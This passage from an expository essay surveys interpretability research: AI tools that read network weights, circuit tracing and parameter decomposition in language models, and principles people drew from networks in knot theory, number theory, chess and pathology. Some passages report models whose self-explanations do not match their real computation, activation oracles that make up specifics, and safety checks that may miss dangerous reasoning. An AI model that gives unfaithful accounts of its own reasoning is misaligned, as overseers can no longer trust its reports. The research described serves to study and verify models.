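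Astra never identified the condition or described the misbehaviour. In the second version, it usually attributed a different fault to the model, even when its choice was correct. Goworek and colleagues think the first version was easier because they had trained the two models separately, which left differences throughout the weights. Astra could detect that something unusual had happened in training without identifying what the model would do as a result.

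*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether language models can tell if a network contains a skill at all. Some tasks requested a skill that the network had learned but that a fault was blocking, and others requested one it had never learned. The language models could analyse the weights and had to say which requests were impossible. Three Claude models scored about 0.5 out of 1, roughly the score expected from guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, scored 0.26. GPT-6.1-sol had scored 0.93 on ten tasks about reading weights, so a language model can evidently be good at identifying what a small network does and still be unable to tell a blocked skill from one that was never learned.

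### Descriptions from a second opaque system

A person who asks Astra about a network receives a few paragraphs from Astra, which is itself a huge trained network. If the paragraphs are right, the person can survey the principle and perhaps use it, even though Astra recovered it. But the wording may not reveal an error, and the reading model's stated confidence isn't a dependable guide either. On the Atari networks, Claude's confidence averaged 71 per cent for right answers and 23 per cent for wrong ones, but it was about 82 per cent confident when it mistook other tasks for LunarLander.

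The person doesn't have to trust Astra, though, because anyone with the weights can test a description. The simplest test is to run the network on inputs for which the description implies a specific output. A few pictures of frogs and forests would have shown that "frog" was the wrong name for output 4. For the Breakout network, the test covered 49,189 states, and its result doesn't depend on how the programs were produced.

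A description can predict a network's outputs correctly and still be wrong about its steps, since two methods may give the same answers. If the description names particular units, a person can test it by changing them. In the Breakout network, setting the four landing units to the values they take for a different column should move the paddle to that column. If the paddle goes somewhere else, the description is wrong about those units.

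*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a description of a network leaves out anything important. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote small transformers for tasks such as sorting and multiplication, then described each one in at most 200 words. A fresh session tried to rebuild each transformer from only the description and the task. For all 13 such tasks, the rebuilt models answered every hidden test case correctly. Claude can sort numbers without a description, so this result proves little by itself. Better evidence comes from a comparison with models that Claude built from the task alone. The networks rebuilt from descriptions had on average 1.74 times as many adjustable numbers as the originals, compared with 2,043 times as many for those built without descriptions.

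Replacing the second session with a person would directly test whether people can survey and use the description. But Mehta and colleagues' networks were written rather than trained, and there is no reason to expect a 200-word description to be enough for a trained network of any size.

A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis behind it was fully correct. In the MIT team's best-known result, Astra had Python and could run the network a limited number of times. The network was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that kept repeating itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the problem to a signal from two of the model's inner layers and weakened that signal, and the score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Kundu gave Claude the same task. Claude left the inner layers alone and changed how the model chooses its next word, and the score rose from 6.7 to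 58.1 per cent. Both results support the diagnosis that the model was getting stuck, but neither shows where in the weights the problem lies.

A description also has to be specific enough to test. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* examines language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when asked for specifics, the models confidently made them up. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text the other model was processing. A checkable description should therefore take the form of a program, or at least of predictions about particular inputs.

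Omissions are also easier to detect in a program than in a paragraph. The program has to give a move for every board, so a missing rule eventually produces a wrong move. A paragraph can leave out the one rare behaviour that matters even if every sentence in it is true, and testing those sentences won't reveal the gap. Testing a program may still miss a behaviour that depends on a rare input, because the test cases may not include that input.

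The checks also have to be independent of the system that wrote the description. Marasini and colleagues score language models using a tamper-evident log of what the models computed, rather than the models' own accounts. The Turing Institute team had fewer safeguards, since Claude and Astra wrote most of the code for its experiments and nobody had independently reviewed it when the team published. A person could still review it, because a program that runs a network on 49,189 boards and counts the disagreements is short enough to read.

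## Reading the computations of large language models

Nobody has explained a language model of practical size as fully as Nanda and colleagues explained their addition network. But researchers can trace part of what such a model computes on a single prompt and test their account by altering the model. They have also begun to split the weights of small language models into interpretable parts. So people have some access to what these models have learned, although most of what any one model has learned has not yet been interpreted.

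### Why single units mean so little

Looking at what each hidden unit responds to is a poor way to read a language model's computations, because units are typically polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, attribute this partly to superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

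Two units are enough to hold three concepts. Suppose the units can take negative values, and each concept that is present adds the amounts in its row:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| rabbits | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| brackets | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The test for a concept multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that concept's row and adds the results. If only Texas is present, the test for Texas gives 1 and the other two tests give −0.5. If Texas and rabbits are both present, the units are at 0.5 and 0.87, so the tests for those two concepts give about 0.5 and the test for brackets gives about −1. A result above 0.25 therefore means the concept is present. The scheme fails only when all three concepts are present, because the units' values cancel to 0 and 0, just as they would be if no concept were present. If the three rarely occur together, the network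 loses little by storing them this way.

Unit 1 rises for Texas and falls for rabbits and brackets, so someone who studied it alone wouldn't find a concept that anyone has. The network represents each of these concepts as a combination of units, much as Smolensky said.

### Looking for better parts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to encode a model's activations in its own units, called features, and then rebuild the activations from them. It usually has far more features than the layer it is trained on has units. Training rewards it for rebuilding the activations accurately and for using few features at a time. In the example above, an autoencoder that copied the two units would need two features to represent rabbits, while one with a feature for each concept would need only one. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

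A sparse autoencoder shows what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to replace the layers in which a transformer processes each position in the text separately. They kept the attention layers, which move information between positions. Each feature in their transcoders reads from one layer and can add to the output of all later ones.

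In an 18-layer test model, the stand-in's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on only 50 per cent of prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong and those on which it was very confident, so the figure would be higher for ordinary text. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing amounts back in and copy the attention patterns from the original model. These corrections force the stand-in to give exactly the original's output, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. To test that, they have to alter the original model and see whether it changes as the stand-in predicts.

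### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their stand-in had 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first and then the capital, or memorised a similar sentence.

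The researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which, and grouped features with similar meanings. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that favour naming a capital. Together, these activate features that favour the word "Austin". The researchers then changed the groups in the original model.

| Change inside the model | Effect |
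| --- | --- |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "name a capital" features | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt | The model answers "Sacramento" |

These results are hard to explain if the model only recalls a sentence about Dallas. But the graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step method and a shortcut at the same time. The XOR network with two working circuits was a small example of this.

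According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers found a very similar two-step circuit in another model, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, although people had to read these graphs by hand. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have also replicated and extended the tracing work.

Another case is closer to classification. A prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to name another symptom to check. It suggests visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "pre-eclampsia" isn't in the prompt, but features for it become active. The pregnancy contributes most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure and then the other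 findings. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

That comes close to a principle in the sense used here, because it identifies which features of the case decide the diagnosis and roughly how much each counts. However, it covers only one textbook patient, and the same findings might count differently in another. In a more complicated medical example, Lindsey and colleagues found many rules of thumb working in parallel, some medically sounder than others.

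### Three prompts in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They took their published examples from these successes, and they say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The full graphs are also far too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning method typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. An analyst then groups the features by hand to get something like the Dallas diagram, which a person can survey only because it omits most of the computation.

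Other omissions come from the design of the method. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. In one test, the 18-layer model had to finish the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" given its first letter. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly directs the model's attention to the other words, a role their method can't show.

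The stand-in can also differ from the model in the number of steps it takes. Its features can write directly to much later layers, so it may do in one step what the model does in two. Lindsey and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which the graph shows a chain of steps that doesn't exist in the model. They therefore rely most on whether an intervention changes the model's final answer as predicted.

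### How the model adds 36 and 59

People wouldn't need to trace a language model's computations if the model could describe its own method. Lindsey and colleagues used a simple sum to test whether it can. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines these results to get 95.

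When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. They found no sign of this method in the graph. They think the two differ because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums through a separate process that never had to match those explanations. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave reasons for their choice of stockings that didn't match what had influenced it. So the principle a model states may not be the one it uses, and people still have to look inside the model to find out.

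The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in unexpected places, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

By Davies's criterion, this is better evidence of a rule than any number of correct sums, because a single internal cause produces the last digit in cases that look nothing alike. The rule, "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5", is exact, and any child can use it. It is also very narrow, more like one entry in an addition table than a theory of arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

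### Features that change from run to run

A feature is a good term for stating a model's principles only if it belongs to the model rather than to the method used to find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting weights. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in several layers of three language models, although an older type of autoencoder was more stable than the type most researchers now prefer. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

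Later work makes this look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones each had little effect, and most responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

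Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features aren't simply noise. Several of them may together cover the same small region of the activations in every run, but divide it differently each time. Similarly, two maps of a town could show every house in the same place but measure positions along different axes, one using north and east, the other north-east and north-west. If a model stores something in this way, the question of which axes are the real ones may have no answer. People could still describe the region, but they would have to choose the terms themselves.

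### Splitting the weights themselves

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, but the claim that networks hold hidden principles is about weights. A transcoder also replaces part of the model with a different network, so nobody can use it to find and correct the weights responsible for a step. Parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

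They write each grid of weights as a sum of "rank-one" parts. Each part reads one combination of the incoming signals and writes one combination of outputs. For example, take a layer with two inputs, x and y, and two outputs:

- The first output is 3x + y.
- The second output is x + 3y.

One way to split these four weights is into two parts, called Sum and Difference. Sum computes x + y and adds twice that amount to both outputs. Difference computes x − y, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Together they give 2(x + y) + (x − y) = 3x + y for the first output and 2(x + y) − (x − y) = x + 3y for the second, as the original weights do. Another way is to have one part for each output, and the weights alone give no reason to prefer either split.

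We can choose between the two splits by looking at the inputs. Suppose that in practice x and y are always either equal or opposite. When both are 1, their difference is 0, so only Sum contributes to the output. When they are 1 and −1, their sum is 0, so only Difference contributes. The other split needs both of its parts every time. Splitting the layer into Sum and Difference therefore better describes how the network uses its weights, even though both splits are correct arithmetic.

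Bushnaq and colleagues train their parts to meet four conditions:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each part is as simple as possible.
- On each input, anyone can remove the unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much.

The last condition rules out misleading explanations built from redundant parts. Suppose someone adds to the list a duplicate of Sum and a part called Cancel that exactly undoes the duplicate. The parts still add up to the original weights. That person could then claim that the network uses Sum when both inputs are 1 and the duplicate when both are 2, since either part alone gives the right output. But if both inputs are 1, and Sum and the duplicate are on while Cancel is off, the outputs are 8 and 8 instead of 4 and 4. Someone could similarly invent a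 separate part for every training example, producing a lookup table that looks like an explanation. To catch such cases, the training procedure searches for the most damaging combination of removals and adjusts the parts to withstand it.

### What the parts add up to

The decomposition covers the model's 24 internal grids of weights. It omits the table that converts tokens into activations, which holds more than half of the model's 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 parts, but the model used only 9,972 of them. On average, it needed about 205 at each position in a text.

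The whole description is not usefully shorter than the original. Each part consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so the parts in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million weights in the 24 grids. However, a person studying one position can ignore about 98 per cent of the parts. This helps them survey the whole only if accounts of different inputs fit together, which is why the condition about removing parts in any combination matters so much.

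The fit is also imperfect. The table gives the model's loss in predicting the next token, and the last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| What remains in the model | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed parts and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
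| Only the needed parts | 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cut-off | 8% to 12% |

So a small rise in loss is equivalent to undoing a lot of training. The parts identified as needed may account for the model's more common behaviors but not for much of what it learned later.

The parts also do not fully meet the condition about removals. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for removals of supposedly unneeded parts that would damage the model's predictions, and measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, where 0 means no change. The figure was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point the removals had wrecked the predictions.

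The method seems to avoid a common problem with transcoders. Given more features, a transcoder tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features in use depends largely on how many the researcher allows. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted with a different cut-off from the figure of 9,972). This suggests that the number depends on the model and not just on the researchers' settings.

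Parameter decomposition can also explain some of what attention does, which Anthropic's graphs do not explain. Engineers divide each attention layer into "heads" that run in parallel, and one head in this model mostly attends to the preceding token. But Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of parts, spread across several heads, that together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced that attention, and no other removal they tried in the same group of weights had a comparable effect. Analyzing each head separately would have revealed only a piece of the mechanism.

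### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two strongest influences on this prediction. One starts at "princess", where parts in the first layer detect that the word is female. An attention layer carries this information forward to the position of "lost", where another part raises the probability of "her". Removing that last part changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other influence starts at "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns in general, because a pronoun often follows a verb like this.

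Six parts of the model are enough to reproduce this behaviour, and they also work if "lady" replaces "princess". With only those six parts, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. This does not necessarily mean that the six parts are the mechanism and the rest of the model only interferes.

However, when Bushnaq and colleagues restored some of the other parts, choosing the most damaging combination they could find, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six parts favour "her" but don't suppress the parts that favour other words. A circuit more robust to such combinations had 150 parts, but the probability still dropped to 0.443. The researchers didn't try to understand all 150 parts.

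The circuit for the matching sentence about a prince also has six parts, but the ones that carry gender respond to both men and women, and more often to men. When the researchers ran the princess sentence through the prince's circuit, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may treat "his" as the default and switch to "her" only when something indicates a female, though this is still a hypothesis based on two prompts. People can state and use this principle, but they would have no reason to suspect it if they only saw the model get both sentences right.

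Bushnaq and colleagues also changed one of the model's behaviors by hand. They found a part of the model that becomes active at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely at other colons. They changed this part's output so that the model would continue with the letter "o" and produce a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

A standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights made the same change with fewer side effects when it had 947 examples to learn from. With 10 examples, it caused less disturbance near the emoticon but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they picked an easy case, since the model had several parts devoted to emoticons. Still, they made the change by working out what one set of weights was for, which Matthias thought people couldn't do with a network.

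### One matrix in a larger model

A model with 67 million weights is tiny by current standards. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, but only to one grid of weights in an attention layer. The largest model they decomposed throughout was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which they split into 442,368 parts.

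Cao and colleagues' method ties each part to a feature of the activations, so the part is on only when the feature is. It also trains the parts to reproduce the output of the grid under study, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues' method relies on the model's final output, many layers later. Cao and colleagues tested whether the parts made sense by giving a language model five pieces of text, four of which activated a given part, and asking it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

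| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |

On the two larger models, the parts found by the older method made no more sense to the judge than random parts would. Cao and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and the older method's designers might have got better results from it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a technique that works on a four-layer model will work on a commercial one.

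The newer parts are also better targets for editing. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the parts most closely linked to a chosen feature affected that feature, relative to all others, 6.7 times as much as removing random parts did. For the older method, the figure was 0.9, no better than random. However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that people can remove unneeded parts in any combination. They found that this requirement gave mixed or worse results on their tests. Although their parts are easier to read, dropping the requirement leaves less assurance that accounts of different inputs will fit together.

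Researchers traced how GPT-2 small turns information about particular news organisations, such as NBC and Fox, into a more general signal about news. They also found parts of the model that match already known steps in how it picks the right name to finish a sentence. Some of these parts were coarser than expected. For example, one responded to any word that follows a name, when the task seemed to call for a word that follows "John". The researchers only partly understood several others.

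### How much understanding is enough

Researchers differ over what to aim for. Bushnaq and colleagues want a complete account, meaning an algorithm that produces the model's outputs by essentially the same steps. In their view, people would build it by combining accounts of single prompts into accounts of whole behaviours. They acknowledge that this is far off. Their graphs show how strongly one part of the model influenced another on a particular prompt but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph.

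Lindsey and colleagues defend a more modest goal, at least for now. They compare their method to a microscope, which people value for the discoveries it makes possible, and they expect better methods to replace theirs. Paulo and Belrose similarly judge the features of sparse autoencoders by their usefulness.

The princess circuit is a good reason not to settle for partial accounts. Its six parts reproduced the answer, which is the usual test, but were badly misleading about how the model computed it. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same mistake affects much of the earlier research on circuits, because few researchers have searched for the removals that would do the most damage.

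But Bushnaq and colleagues also accept that a demand for completeness can go too far. Parts that are idle on a given input may still have faint stray effects on the output. A long enough search can find a combination of these parts whose effects add up, and a strict test would then count thousands of idle parts as needed. The short account that leaves them out is slightly wrong, but it would mislead people only in extremely rare cases. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest requiring only as much robustness as people need for the changes they want to make, which is fairly close to the modest view.

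When Anthropic released its tracing tools to other researchers in May 2025, it cited chief executive Dario Amodei's view that people's understanding of AI systems lags far behind the systems' abilities. While that gap lasts, users will have to rely on partial accounts of how these models work, even if a complete account is eventually possible.

A partial account of a model's computation can establish that the model contains a certain principle, if researchers find the mechanism and intervene on it, as with the feature for adding 6 and 9. But they need something close to a full account to establish that the model contains nothing else that would change its answers. Lindsey and colleagues say that if a safety check using their method found no dangerous reasoning in a model, they would treat that as only slight evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed it.

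## Principles people have learned from trained networks

People have often taken a useful principle from a network and used it without the network, skipping recovery and survey. They did so without knowing how, or even whether, the network applied the principle.

### A theorem about knots

Mathematicians treat a knot as a closed loop of string and describe it by invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone pulls the loop about. Some invariants come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural geometry with definite lengths and a definite volume. Others come from algebra, such as the signature, a whole number closely linked to four-dimensional geometry. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and the geometry of the space around a knot.

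Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a feedforward network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. On knots held back from training, it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 25 per cent. Its wrong answers were all off by 2, the smallest possible error, since a knot's signature is always even.

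To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated how much a slight change in each one changed the network's error, averaged over many knots. Three stood out, all describing a tube around the string. The tube's surface unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side, of length L, runs along the string, and the other goes around it. The second side extends a distance *a* in the direction of the first and a distance *b* at right angles to it. A new network that received only L, *a* and *b* did as well as the original.

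This method identifies inputs but doesn't give a formula. The mathematicians found the formula themselves. They defined the "natural slope" as L × *a* / (*a*² + *b*²), which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, and noticed that it is usually close to twice the signature. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for two knots:

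| Knot | L | *a* | *b* | Natural slope | Twice the signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stevedore knot | 3.928 | 0.724 | 1.016 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.723 | −1.284 | 0.5145 | −18.6 | −16 |

The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap between the last two columns is at most a fixed multiple of the knot's volume, plus a constant. Several large collections of knots supported this, but they refuted it with knots they had designed for the purpose.

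Suppose three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction, and someone gives them many full twists. Each twist changes the natural slope by about 9 but twice the signature by only about 8, so after 100 twists the gap between them has grown by about 100. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so volume alone cannot limit the gap. The theorem they eventually proved therefore also uses the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. The gap is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of this radius. The constant must be at least 0.234, and they suspect that 0.3 is enough.

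Topologists can use this theorem without the network. For example, it limits which ways of cutting out the tube around a knot and gluing it back differently can produce a result without this kind of geometry. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022), by other researchers, calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result so far from applying machine learning to knots.

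It is less certain that the theorem describes what the network was doing. A simple linear model given only the natural slope predicts the signature with 78 per cent accuracy, the same as the network, and Davies and colleagues conclude that the slope captures everything the network had extracted from the geometry. That is plausible, but the evidence would be stronger if the two models also made the same mistakes, and stronger still if the slope were found among the network's hidden units. The mathematicians did not need this evidence, because the theorem is true of knots regardless of what the network does.

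The same paper describes a second project, on polynomials calculated from pairs of permutations. For 40 years, mathematicians had suspected that each polynomial depends only on a certain unlabelled graph. A network predicted the polynomials from these graphs fairly well, and the parts of the graphs that most affected its predictions contained unexpectedly many edges of one type. This pattern led the researchers to a way of splitting each graph in two and a proven formula for calculating the polynomial from the pieces. The proof covers only one way of splitting the graph, and that split still depends on the labels. If the formula works for every similar split, as it did for about three million graphs they checked, the conjecture is true.

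### Waves in elliptic curves

A much simpler classifier led to another discovery, a new pattern in elliptic curves (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Murmurations*). Elliptic curves are equations such as y² + y = x³ − x. A curve has rank 0 if only finitely many pairs of fractions solve the equation, and a higher rank if infinitely many do. No known method is proven to find the rank of every curve.

An easier calculation works for any prime number. For 11, it means counting the pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to 10 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by 11. The curve above has 16 such pairs, five more than 11, so its discrepancy at 11 is −5.

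He and colleagues described each curve by its discrepancies at many primes and trained a classifier to predict the rank. It distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 96 per cent. The classifier was a logistic regression, which is in effect a network with no hidden units, so it only had to find a good weighted sum of the discrepancies. Number theorists had known of such a sum for decades from a conjecture by Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, and He and colleagues say that the learned weights are close to the ones in that sum.

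The new pattern appeared when they asked why the classifier worked so well. *Mathematical Data Science* (2025) describes the question as whether the discrepancies have some structure of their own that determines the rank. If a weighted sum can separate the ranks, the typical discrepancies of each rank must differ. He and colleagues therefore averaged the discrepancies over many curves of similar complexity, with even and odd ranks separate. These are some of the averages for one small group:

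| Prime | 2 | 13 | 29 | 53 | 79 | 97 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even rank | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Odd rank | −0.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.8 |

Number theorists expect curves of higher rank to have more solutions, which would make their discrepancies negative. The odd-rank average is negative at the prime 13, but positive at 53 and negative again by 97. The same wave reappears, stretched out, in groups of more complex curves, with its peaks in the same relative places, even though the groups share no curves. The researchers called the waves murmurations, after the shapes that flocks of starlings make. Nina Zubrilina and others have since proved theorems about them.

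Anyone with a table of elliptic curves can calculate these averages without a classifier. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted the pattern in the data they had in the 1950s. So people found this principle in the data rather than in a network's weights, although they looked for it because the classifier had succeeded.

A more powerful network might not have helped. Researchers did detect murmurations when they applied standard interpretability tools to convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition) trained on elliptic curves. But those networks relied mostly on Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists already used to predict rank, so working out how they worked would mostly have meant rediscovering a known formula.

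### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Chess provides the most direct test of whether people can learn from a network, because researchers have taught grandmasters with examples from AlphaZero and then tested them on new positions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 rating points, so the disagreements probably involved ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

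AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with several it rejected. They then looked for what they call a concept, a weighted sum of a few activations that is higher at every step of the chosen continuation than at the same step of the rejected ones.

Most of these concepts were no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice:

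- **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
- **Is it new to people?** They checked whether patterns of activation from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the concept better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

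Fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts passed both filters. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names the four players who studied them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

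| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The journal article prints the last player's second score as 7 of 15, but its percentages and the preprint's fit 7 of 16.)

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because results like these can't have a standard error below about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. With the larger error, the gain would probably still be more than luck, but by a much narrower margin.

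A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers compared concept positions with random positions from AlphaZero's games only when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and the concept positions worked better. The grandmasters may simply have learned that the answer was likely to be a strange move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions for the same amount of time would have helped to settle this, although there are very few players of this strength to recruit.

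In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training, and two of four new ones afterwards.

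Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, though they admit that this may not capture it fully. Nobody could find the bishop move from that description, so if the grandmaster did learn the concept, they learned it from examples, as people acquire much of their tacit knowledge. The grandmaster would then be able to use the concept without being able to state it in full.

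Other concepts didn't transfer. One was to gain space on the board even if it meant losing a pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle based on this concept before training, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new one afterwards. The preprint suggests that people may need more examples of such ideas because they put king safety and material ahead of space.

### Tumour cells next to fat

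In medicine, researchers have used networks to find features that doctors can look for themselves. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021) describes a network that predicts patients' survival from microscope slides of their tumours. To find out what the network relied on, the researchers grouped small areas of the slides into clusters and compared the network's risk scores across them. The highest-risk cluster showed tumour cells close to fat cells, so they called it the tumour-adipose feature.

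They could only guess why fat mattered. It might reflect obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, or fat cells might help the cancer. The fat might also just be a sign of a tumour with a ragged, invasive edge.

*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) reports that pathologists have since learned to recognise and score the feature, and that it helps to predict how patients fare, so people can use it without the network. Other pathologists had independently described a very similar feature, in which cancer cells at the edge of a tumour touch fat cells with no other tissue in between. This makes the feature more likely to be real, but it also means that medicine would probably have found it without the network.

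The rule people learned is simpler than what the networks do. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 review, points out that pathologists record tumour contact with fat only as present or absent. For the feature the network found, however, widespread contact carries a higher risk than a small patch.

Networks of this kind respond to more than fat. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, also from 2026, studied more than 4,000 patients in four groups. The networks' risk scores were higher for tumours in contact with fat, but also for tumours whose cells looked very abnormal, had broken away in small clusters, or had spread to the lymph nodes. Pathologists already knew to look for all of these features.

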